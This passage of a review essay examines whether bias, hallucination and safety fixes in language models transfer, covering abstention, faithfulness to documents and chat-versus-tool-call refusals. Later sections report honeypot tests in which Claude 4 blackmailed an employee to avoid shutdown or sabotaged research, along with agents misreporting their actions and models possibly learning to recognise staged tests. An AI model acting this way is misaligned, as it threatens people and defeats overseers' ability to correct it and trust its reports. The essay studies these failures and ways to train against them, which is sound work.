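Chand and colleagues attribute this to models representing gender, race, religion and profession in overlapping ways, so that changing one disturbs the others. They point to religion, which showed both the largest improvements and the largest harms. But StereoSet has only 78 usable religion items in this format, compared with 976 for race, and a single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points. The small sample could explain these extremes as well as anything inside the models could.

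Steering doesn't always have these side effects. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, trained one small model on stereotypes and another on their opposites, then used the difference between the two to adjust a larger model's word choices. They report that adjustments built for race did not make gender or religious bias worse. The experiment was small, with a single run per setting, but it suggests that the harm depends on the technique.

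### Ordinary fine-tuning carries over unevenly

Chand and colleagues' study leaves out fine-tuning, the method developers use most. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) help fill that gap in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They mainly studied whether fixes made in English work in other languages, but they also broke their results down by type of bias.

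Their larger dataset contained about 95,000 English sentences that people had rewritten to change the gender, race or age of whoever was mentioned. After fine-tuning on these, Llama 3.1 8B showed less gender bias on StereoSet in all six languages tested. Profession bias followed much the same pattern, although the training data did not address it. Religious bias improved only in English and Spanish. Racial bias, which the data did address, did not improve in French or German.

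The fix probably helped with profession bias because many stereotypes about jobs are also stereotypes about gender. A model trained on thousands of sentences in which "he" becomes "she" has also had some training on stereotypes about nurses and engineers. Stereotypes about religions are less related to the changed words. On this reading, the fix worked for the stereotypes that the training data covered, and the labels "profession" and "religion" were poor predictors of where it would transfer.

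Another test used multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In English, only age and gender bias fell, but in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish most other biases fell as well. This wider effect is surprising because the fix was made in English, and damage to the model may partly explain it. Fine-tuning on this dataset sharply reduced the models' ability to answer questions and to reply in the right language. A model that interprets a sentence less accurately may also show weaker bias about whom it describes. Neplenbroek and colleagues partly guarded against this by scoring only questions that the model could answer when ordinary first names replaced the groups.

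Covering a group in the training data did not always reduce bias about that group either. A second dataset, for preference training, had 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion, but it did not substantially improve Llama 3.1's StereoSet results for any of the three. The dataset may have been too small, since it worked better on two other models.

### Whether teaching a procedure helps

A model might generalise better if it learned how to deal with stereotypes instead of the right answers about particular groups. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, tried this with five techniques that psychologists have used to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it is unfair and replaces it with a fairer statement. In another, it imagines someone who contradicts the stereotype. Each technique uses the same steps whichever group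 the stereotype is about.

The researchers applied these procedures in several ways. They fine-tuned models on 500 biased statements, each followed by a worked correction, together with 100 ordinary examples. They also tried guided revision, in which the model answers a question and then revises its answer using instructions for one of the procedures. Guided revision needs no training, but it roughly doubles the time per answer.

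To test transfer between groups, Raj and colleagues restricted the training examples to gender and measured other biases in Llama 3.1 8B. All five procedures reduced bias on the unseen groups on average, which is the opposite of what Chand and colleagues found. The largest reduction was 14.8, which the paper gives both as a percentage and as percentage points. Its chart shows percentages of the original bias, so the figure is probably a percentage, the more modest reading. If a model's score was 10 points from the ideal, a 14.8% reduction would bring it about 1.5 points closer.

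The main experiments suggest that training on the procedure had little effect, even though the training data covered nine types of bias and the models didn't need to generalise to new groups. The table shows their scores on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a near-identical alternative. The ideal score is 50.

| Model | No fix | Training only | Revision only | Both |
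|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 | 64.2 | 45.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 63.5 | 63.3 | 47.7 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.1 | 67.0 | 48.2 | 47.3 |

Training alone barely changed the scores, whereas revision moved all three models' scores slightly past 50. Adding training to revision helped the smallest model but made the two larger models' scores slightly worse.

Raj and colleagues also looked for explicit signs of the three steps in 50 free-form responses from Llama 3.1 8B. They found none after training alone, but found them in 58% of responses when the trained model also received instructions to revise. The model could have followed the steps without labelling them, but its bias scores changed little, so the simpler explanation is that it had learned the procedure and seldom used it unprompted.

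Revision works across groups because the instruction to look for stereotypes is included with every question, whatever group the question is about, so the model doesn't have to identify when the procedure applies. This may be a good way to reduce bias, but it isn't evidence that a fix learned on one group has spread to another.

So teaching a procedure doesn't yet explain why some fixes carry over and others don't. The cross-lingual study found some transfer to profession after training on rewritten sentences without a procedure, though it used far more data. A fair comparison would train two copies of a model on the same statements about gender, one with the worked steps and one with only the final correction, then test both on religion and race with no extra instructions.

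Guided revision also reduced negative portrayals in one kind of sentence but increased them in another. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B continued sentences about people from different groups, and an automatic classifier judged whether the result portrayed the person negatively. Revision cut negative portrayals from 20.9% to 13.1% in sentences about how others regarded the person, but raised them from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about the person's job. The overall rate fell only slightly, from 10.7% to 10.3%.

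In another free-writing test, training and revision together cut a harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but raised the score for refusing or deflecting from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. The model had mostly stopped completing the sentences, so the lower harm score was a false success, like the one blanket refusal produces in jailbreak tests.

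## Hallucination fixes and the different causes of false statements

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as true. Models make such statements for several largely separate reasons, although the word suggests a single fault that a developer could train away. Chen and colleagues, for instance, scored unsupported claims and concealed uncertainty as two separate failures out of the ten they measured.

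Researchers often sort hallucinations by what they contradict. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) also separates hallucination from factuality. It judges extrinsic hallucinations against the training data, so a model that accurately repeats an error from that data is wrong but is not hallucinating in this sense. However, the cause of a false statement matters more than what it contradicts for predicting whether a fix will transfer, because the cause determines which training can help.

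### Five causes and the training that would remove them

Some false statements come from facts the model never learned. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% wrong.

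Their more general result links making true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones, and the model counts as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_test − V/E − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_test is its error rate on the test. V is the number of plausible statements that are true, E is the number that are false, and δ is a calibration error that pretraining tends to keep small. Each person has 364 possible false birthdays, so V/E is tiny. If the model can't tell real birthdays from invented ones, err_test approaches one half and the bound approaches one, so the model nearly always gives a wrong date. The bound applies to base models, and post-training can avoid it by teaching the model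 to decline to answer.

More training data can supply missing facts, but learning people's birthdays doesn't improve how a model reads a contract. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that most gains on factual questions have come from added knowledge, and that models have become little better at recognising what they don't know. If so, a falling error rate on these questions is weak evidence of how a model will handle a question it can't answer.

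A model may also guess because its training rewarded guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is better than "I don't know" even when p is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues see this as the main reason confident hallucinations survive post-training. If each wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score 2p − 1 on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when p was above one half. Training on that score changes when the model answers, but it doesn't teach the model new facts or stop it from answering wrongly when it has confidently misread a document.

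Other false statements contradict material in the prompt. A model may ignore a supplied document and answer from memory, or it may misread the text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. To reduce failures with documents, a developer can reward answers that the supplied text supports, especially where the text conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining. This training does little when a user asks a question without supplying a document.

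Sometimes the user supplies the falsehood, for example by asking why a scientist won a prize that she never won. Training for this case needs examples in which the right response corrects the question. Training a model to admit ignorance may not help, because the model may already contain the correct information. Training it to answer from documents could even make the problem worse, because such training often includes deliberately false documents and rewards the model for following them, whereas false-premise training rewards it for rejecting a false claim in the prompt. A model trained on both would have to learn when to report what a source says and when to correct a user's assumption.

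Finally, a model working as an agent may misreport its own actions, such as by saying that it ran a program's tests when it didn't. A developer could compare each report with the log of what the agent did and penalise mismatches. This need not change how much the model knows about the world or how it handles a user's question that rests on a false assumption.

### A model that admits ignorance but misstates a document

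Developers usually teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to give a definite answer, by first testing what it knows. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes how they ask the model many questions, treat those it gets wrong as beyond its knowledge, and fine-tune it to decline those and answer the rest. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early version of this method, produced very high refusal rates on unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuning left them low.

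*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) offers an explanation of why this works. When a model gets an unfamiliar question, its answer tends to resemble the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were confident answers, the model produces a similar confident answer, and if they were "I don't know", it tends to say that. The fix can therefore spread to new subjects, but only if the questions are unfamiliar to the model.

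Suppose a developer successfully applies this fix using obscure trivia. When asked for a minor botanist's birthday, the model now says it doesn't know. A user then pastes in a lease that requires 45 days' notice and asks how much notice to give. The model answers 30 days, because most leases in its pretraining data required 30.

The lease question is unlike the trivia. It is familiar, and the model assigns a high probability to its wrong answer, so the learned link between unfamiliar questions and "I don't know" doesn't apply. Abstaining would also be wrong, since the lease contains the answer. The developer needs examples that reward the model for taking the answer from the text, and the trivia data had none.

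Real models show the same gap between knowing facts and following documents. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks and Reinforcement Learning* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of a set of factual questions correctly without a document. The model scored 47.5% when each question came with a document that contradicted the well-known fact and the document's answer counted as correct.

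Si and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 synthetic questions with supplied passages, some of them deliberately false. Accuracy on FaithEval, a test with contradictory documents, rose from 52.0% to 74.6%, closing 47% of the gap to a perfect score. Accuracy on the same questions without documents, which depends on the model's recall of facts, stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if misstating a document and recalling a fact wrongly have different causes.

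A fix can also fail to transfer between tasks that use the same type of document. Si and colleagues tested Context-DPO, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer short answers that are faithful to a document over short answers that are not. On short-answer questions with contradictory documents, it raised Llama-3-8B's score from 49.2% to 66.3%. On FaithEval, which pairs contradictory documents with multiple-choice questions, the score fell from 52.0% to 37.5%. The form of the answer evidently mattered, as the form of the request did in refusal training.

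Their own method had a similar problem until they changed the reward. When they rewarded only correct short answers, the model copied fragments of the document even when asked for a summary, and its average quality score for long answers was 23.5. In the final version, they also rewarded long answers that let the model work out the correct short answer, and the model scored 79.7.

A more general reward for answers supported by the supplied context can avoid this narrowness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward included an automatic judgement of whether the context supported each answer. The training questions were unrelated to FaithEval, yet the FaithEval score improved substantially, while accuracy on the kind of questions used in training fell slightly. The improvement transferred to a new dataset, but within one type of hallucination.

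### Training on one type and testing on another

Testing whether a hallucination fix transfers requires training a model to reduce one type of hallucination and measuring the other type before and after. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in both directions in *Two Birds with One Stone*, using three models of about 7 billion weights. Different scores on different hallucination benchmarks can't show that a fix failed to transfer, because the benchmarks involve no training.

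They studied factual errors with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and scored answers for being both true and informative. They studied faithfulness to a text with questions about how events in a passage relate. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each kind of data.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Passage score | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | Nothing further | 15.1 | 59.5 |
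| DeepSeek 7B | Passages | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | TruthfulQA | 3.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Nothing further | 26.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | Passages | 27.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | TruthfulQA | 15.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Nothing further | 17.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Passages | 23.7 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 12.7 | 62.5 |

In all three models, training on either kind of data improved results on that kind and worsened results on the other. This negative transfer is consistent, but it may have little to do with hallucination itself. The experiment had no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated data, so ordinary forgetting could explain much of the decline. TruthfulQA scores also fell partly because answers became less informative. After passage training, the share of DeepSeek's answers that were true fell from 70.1% to 65.1%, and the share that were informative fell from 84.8% to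 71.8%.

The passage questions also measure faithfulness only loosely, because understanding that one event caused another is a different skill from correctly repeating a notice period. Si and colleagues' training is closer to the problem in the lease example, and it left factual recall intact. Neither group tested whether its training changed how models handle false premises or report their own actions.

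Wang and colleagues also avoided the conflict by identifying attention heads associated with both kinds of test and adjusting the activity of those heads directly. In Llama 2, this raised the passage score to 26.1 and the TruthfulQA score to 67.1, and the other two models also improved on both. Their proof that a suitable shared region must exist is circular, since it assumes that any mixture of a factual and a faithful state belongs to both regions. The scores are still good evidence that one intervention can help with both failures.

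Other methods improve both faithfulness to supplied material and factual accuracy, but not equally. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) tested a method meant to make a model's internal checks less alike, so that they don't all fail together. With the best setting for each test, faithfulness scores rose by 17.9% and factual accuracy scores by 8.4%. The paper explains that better checking can't supply a fact the model lacks. That fits the difference, but the factual accuracy figure is an average of only two tests, both versions of TruthfulQA.

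### Reasoning training and the loss of abstention

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming. This has improved accuracy but made the models worse at abstaining, even though working through a problem gives them more opportunity to detect that information is missing.

The main evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which assembled over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on events after the model's training, are matters of opinion, leave out essential details or don't make clear what the user wants. A smaller model classified whether each response abstained, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

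The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information, even though reasoning training had raised accuracy on the answerable versions. Giving one of the reasoning models, s1.1, more room to reason generally made it more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

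The models had often detected the problem, since their written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were usually definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a general instruction describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often. So the failure comes at least partly from how the models learned to respond to their uncertainty.

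The pattern has persisted in newer models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models abstained less well than their ordinary counterparts, and that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. They trained four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning shortened by 44%, with little loss on answerable questions. But they trained and tested on similar mixtures of unanswerable questions, so the result doesn't show whether training on one type would improve abstention on the others.

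Kirichenko and colleagues' study of Tülu 3 comes closer to showing how training can affect the types differently. Tülu's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could track changes in abstention. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention in most of the six situations but made it worse when a question lacked essential details, with a sharp drop during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention again. The first two stages moved closely related behaviours in opposite directions, although this wasn't a test of a targeted fix because Tülu's developers weren't aiming at any one type of hallucination.

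Rewarding correct answers can also make a model less faithful to documents. In *GRACE* (2026), reinforcement learning on task scores alone improved the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. A second judge found a similar fall. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both answers and faithfulness. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models can reach the correct answer through steps that the document doesn't support, so the answer score may not reveal this problem.

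### Abstention that carried over from mathematics to facts

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports the largest transfer. The researchers first confirmed that reinforcement learning on mathematics made models less likely to decline to answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% after.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary quantity. Saying "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems and nothing on the others. The Qwen2.5-7B base model trained with the replacements refused 73% of new unanswerable problems of this kind, compared with 1% when trained without them. It also refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 1% without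 the replacements, although all the training problems were mathematical.

The gain on the neighbouring failure was therefore larger than the gain on the target. The factual questions may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable, since a missing quantity in a competition problem can be hard to spot. Alternatively, the model may have become readier to say "I don't know" about anything outside mathematics. It wasn't refusing everything, because its accuracy on five sets of answerable maths problems fell by 0 to 8 points. Testing it on answerable factual questions would have distinguished the two explanations, but Song and colleagues didn't do this.

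Offering a model a way to abstain can also produce abstentions that have little to do with uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" as an option on true-or-false questions led models to choose it 34.5% of the time and cut accuracy by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with unrelated random words had a similar effect. Song and colleagues' prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and they calculated the refusal rate by counting exactly that reply. Training may have strengthened a general tendency to give it.

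Even on the favourable reading, the transfer was between two kinds of question that nobody could answer from the information available. It doesn't show that the model became better at recognising facts it had failed to learn, and Song and colleagues didn't test misread documents, false premises or false reports of actions. The amount of training data also mattered. With the 10% share, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only 1% of new problems of the target kind, up from 0%. Its average refusal rate across the unanswerable tests reached about 90% with a 30% share.

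This kind of training can easily do too little or too much, as it did in search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), fine-tuning on examples of refusal left the refusal rate at around 10–13%. In reinforcement learning from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9% of the time.

### Transfer in code and image models

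A code model can hallucinate by calling functions or importing packages that don't exist. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight code model on one type of hallucination at a time and tested it on four types. Before fine-tuning, the model's output exactly matched the missing code 42.8% of the time. Training on invented methods, invented parameters or undefined variables each raised this to about 57%, while training on invented imports lowered it to 25.5%.

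The training data casts doubt on Erfanian and colleagues' conclusion that the three successful types share a general lesson about not inventing names. The fine-tuning used only the real line of code from each example, not the invented alternative. For methods, parameters and variables, the real lines came from the same pool of ordinary code, so the three training sets were nearly equivalent. Only the import set differed, because its real lines were all import statements. The model trained on it seems to have learned to produce short, import-like text, and its score for completing calls to software libraries fell from 53.9% to 15.8%.

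Models that read images offer a better comparison, because their mistakes can concern whether an object is present, what it looks like or how it relates to other objects. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used questions about whether objects were present to find the internal pathways behind such mistakes, then intervened on those pathways. With no further tuning, the intervention cut mistakes about relations between objects by 36–47% in three of five models. It transferred less well to mistakes about attributes such as colour. The paper suggests that these mistakes depend on partly different circuits.

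Fine-tuning an image model can also transfer to a new task when the type of mistake stays the same. In a small experiment, *GHOST* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL on generated images, including ones designed to make a model report an object that wasn't there. The model's score on a separate test of which objects were present in an image rose from 88.7 to 93.2, and the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. Its performance on general questions about images barely changed.

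## Safety training on conversations and the behaviour of agents

Developers have done most safety training on conversations, but an agent also makes tool calls, which are structured commands that send an email, move money or change a record. If training on conversations affects only what a model writes, the model may refuse a harmful request in chat but carry it out when it has the tools.

One explanation is that post-training shapes a model's behaviour only in the settings its training data includes, and that elsewhere the model relies on expectations it learned in pretraining. Chat data contains many examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request, but perhaps none of an assistant with unsupervised access to a company's inbox. For that situation, the model's expectations come mostly from novels, news and forum posts, including a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines.

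### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues measured how often a refusal in chat carries over to tool calls (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026). They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets. Each set contained the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that pressured the model. The tools could, for example, start a wire transfer or change a student's grade. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to classify calls as unsafe, for instance because a call asked for protected data or left out a required approval. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless requests made with tools, so false alarms explain little of the result.

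Their main measure counts only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

failure to carry over = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / all harmful requests refused in chat

A model that rarely refuses in chat therefore can't raise or lower its score that way. The table shows results for five open models without the added pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Harmful requests leading to an unsafe call with tools | Failure to carry over |
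|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to fail once it had tools. Command R had the lowest score partly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Blanket refusal can make a jailbreak fix look successful in a similar way.

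The tool prompts named the tools explicitly and the chat prompts didn't, so the wording changed along with the setting. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found many more violations with tools even when identical prompts had produced refusals in text-only use. A model can also refuse in its text and make the forbidden call anyway within a single run, and Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, built a benchmark to count such cases. They also cite an earlier study in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people had rewritten the prompts, although it refused the same requests in chat.

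Some of the models could apply their safety training to tool calls when reminded. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the rate at which this training failed to carry over was 25% for Gemma and 63% for Qwen under a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A system prompt with explicit safety rules cut those rates to 3% and 39%. Mistral's rate barely changed, going from 25% to 23%. Gemma, at least, must have learned something relevant to tool calls that it often didn't use without a reminder.

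Measurements inside the models partly support this explanation. Gupta and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that separated harmful chat requests from harmless ones. Activation along this direction (the refusal signal) was weaker with tools present in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) also reports that a direction taken from chat inputs separates harmful from harmless requests less well once the input includes an agent's role description and tool specifications. But a weakened refusal signal is only part of the problem. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, they prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools. The models seldom made a safe call instead.

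### Three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour

None of these studies compared models before and after safety training, so they show that a gap exists but not how it arose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, were better placed to find out because they work at Anthropic and could examine and change how the company trains its models.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models with honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that offer a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model handles an organisation's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

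The researchers concluded that this kind of behaviour arose largely because the safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had been ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat. The researchers also considered whether the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and whether training for other abilities, such as coding, had caused it as a side effect.

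On this account, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continues it the way such stories usually go. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name, as though the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. It still misbehaved quite often under that name. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same fine-tuning as a model that had not seen the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved less in the honeypots, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other staged situations. This result would be expected if the behaviour came from expectations learned in pretraining.

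In another experiment, which tested coverage more directly, the researchers took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The users' messages stayed the same and the tools were never useful for the task, so the model got no practice at acting as an agent. Its behaviour in the honeypots still improved faster than with the plain chat tasks, by a small but significant margin. Adding some features of an agent's work to familiar requests apparently helped the training carry over to the honeypots. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, we can't tell which mattered more.

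Their evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. They point out that honeypot behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model that had received none of their new training. If reinforcement learning were causing the problem, the behaviour should have got worse. But this run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. The result counts against the idea that harmlessness training rewarded blackmail, but it does little to show whether training on coding or other skills contributed. To test that, the researchers would have to run reinforcement learning on those skills alone and measure honeypot behaviour before and after.

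### Declining the bait, with and without reasons

The team first tried to fix the behaviour by training the model on scenarios similar to the honeypot tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A model acting as judge removed every transcript in which the assistant chose the unethical option, leaving about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

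Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misbehaviour rate across the three honeypot evaluations from 22% to 15%, only 32% of the possible improvement. This is surprisingly little, given that every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. The fix had limited success even on the failure it targeted, where it didn't need to transfer to neighbouring ones.

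The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, and got even worse results. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of how an agent should behave in such situations. If so, the gap in coverage affected the preference model too, and more reinforcement learning with the same model as grader might not have closed it.

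The researchers then improved the responses by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt while it generated them, for example to operate openly, respect established rules and leave important decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model was fine-tuned only on the resulting behaviour. The assistant declined the bait in both sets of transcripts, but it said more about why when it had the extra instructions.

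Two of the published examples show the difference. In one, generated without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It spends most of its answer on vessel safety and its other goals, then rules out sabotage in one sentence. In the other, generated with those instructions, an AI responsible for security could alter performance data to avoid an unfair comparison. It reasons that this would falsify records, calls the comparison inadequate and plans to object through the proper channels.

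Training on the best set of these fuller responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, which was 86% of the possible improvement. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. Training on about 85 million tokens of the fuller responses reduced the rate to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for a good action than from the action alone. This is plausible because the reasons for refusing to sabotage a rival's software overlap with the reasons for refusing to blackmail an employee, even though the refusals themselves have little in common. The extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that two datasets with the same decisions can have very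 different effects.

### Advice to a user as training for an agent

The researchers obtained the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data, using 3 million tokens of a very different kind. In these examples, a user asks for advice about a situation where they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the values and character it wants the model to have.

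In one example, a security specialist at an electricity grid says that attacks move faster than staff can approve countermeasures, and asks how much of the network an automated defence should be allowed to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number and leaves the decision with the people responsible for the grid. It suggests ways to speed up approvals and to let the system take small, reversible steps without approval. The assistant is advising on someone else's dilemma and has no actions of its own to take.

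This success suggests that Claude 4 didn't misbehave only because its safety training consisted of chat, since more chat fixed the problem. The subject of the conversations probably matters as well. Ordinary harmlessness training mostly concerns users who ask for something harmful, but in the blackmail scenario nobody does. The model has to decide for itself whether its goal justifies breaking a rule, and the advice examples cover that question at length. On this reading, the old training lacked both agentic settings and this kind of decision, and adding examples of the decision was enough to improve behaviour in agentic settings, even though the new data didn't include any.

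Most of the benefit of the advice data depended on rewriting the responses. To make the data, Claude drafted a prompt and improved it, then wrote a response and rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The model trained on data from the full procedure misbehaved about 1% of the time. When the researchers skipped the final rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22% and worse than the 15% from plain honeypot transcripts. When they skipped improving the prompts, the rate was only 2%. A team that had tried advice data with only first-draft responses would have concluded that such data didn't work.

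The advice data was also closer to the honeypots than it first appears. The procedure for generating it started from a summary of the problem (a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked for principles relevant to it. The researchers also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, so the honeypots were not a held-out benchmark, which is a test used neither to train a fix nor to choose between versions of it. Some of the low rate could come from picking the version that happened to score best. Both points make an independent test important.

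### How passing the test can hide the problem

For the independent test, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's behavioural audit, an open-ended test in which another model invents scenarios to bring out bad behaviour. Training on the staged scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared, ahead of the model trained on the 85-million-token dataset, which had done equally well in the honeypots.

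Before a repair, a honeypot score is useful because it indicates how a model behaves outside the test. A model that blackmails someone in a staged scenario may well do other harmful things in situations that nobody has staged. After training on near-copies of the scenario, the score can stop being a guide to that wider behaviour, because it may improve while the behaviour stays the same.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all tempting situations, and one situation in a hundred resembles the developer's honeypots. The model also misbehaves in 20% of the honeypots, so they give a correct estimate of the overall rate. The developer then trains on similar scenarios until misbehaviour there falls to zero, and nothing else changes. The model now misbehaves in 19.8% of situations overall, but its honeypot score is 0%. The training has removed a hundredth of the problem, and the developer, who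 has no other test, can no longer detect the rest. The training may also have taught the model to recognise staged tests, in which case similar honeypots would miss the problem too.

Something similar seems to have happened with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two production models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very unlike the honeypots, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and Anthropic was also changing other parts of its training. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, because the researchers varied little besides the dataset.

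Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a problem that really is narrow, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak. They object to using narrow training on a symptom of a broader problem. But a developer has to judge how broad a failure is before choosing the repair, and can't determine this from the test that first revealed the failure.

A further limitation is that Anthropic designed the training as well as the honeypots and the audit. The experiments mostly used its small and medium-sized models, and the researchers acknowledge that other companies may get different results. Even a broad audit covers a finite set of situations, so the advice data may also have left gaps that the audit did not find.

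### Sycophancy, reward tampering and reward hacking

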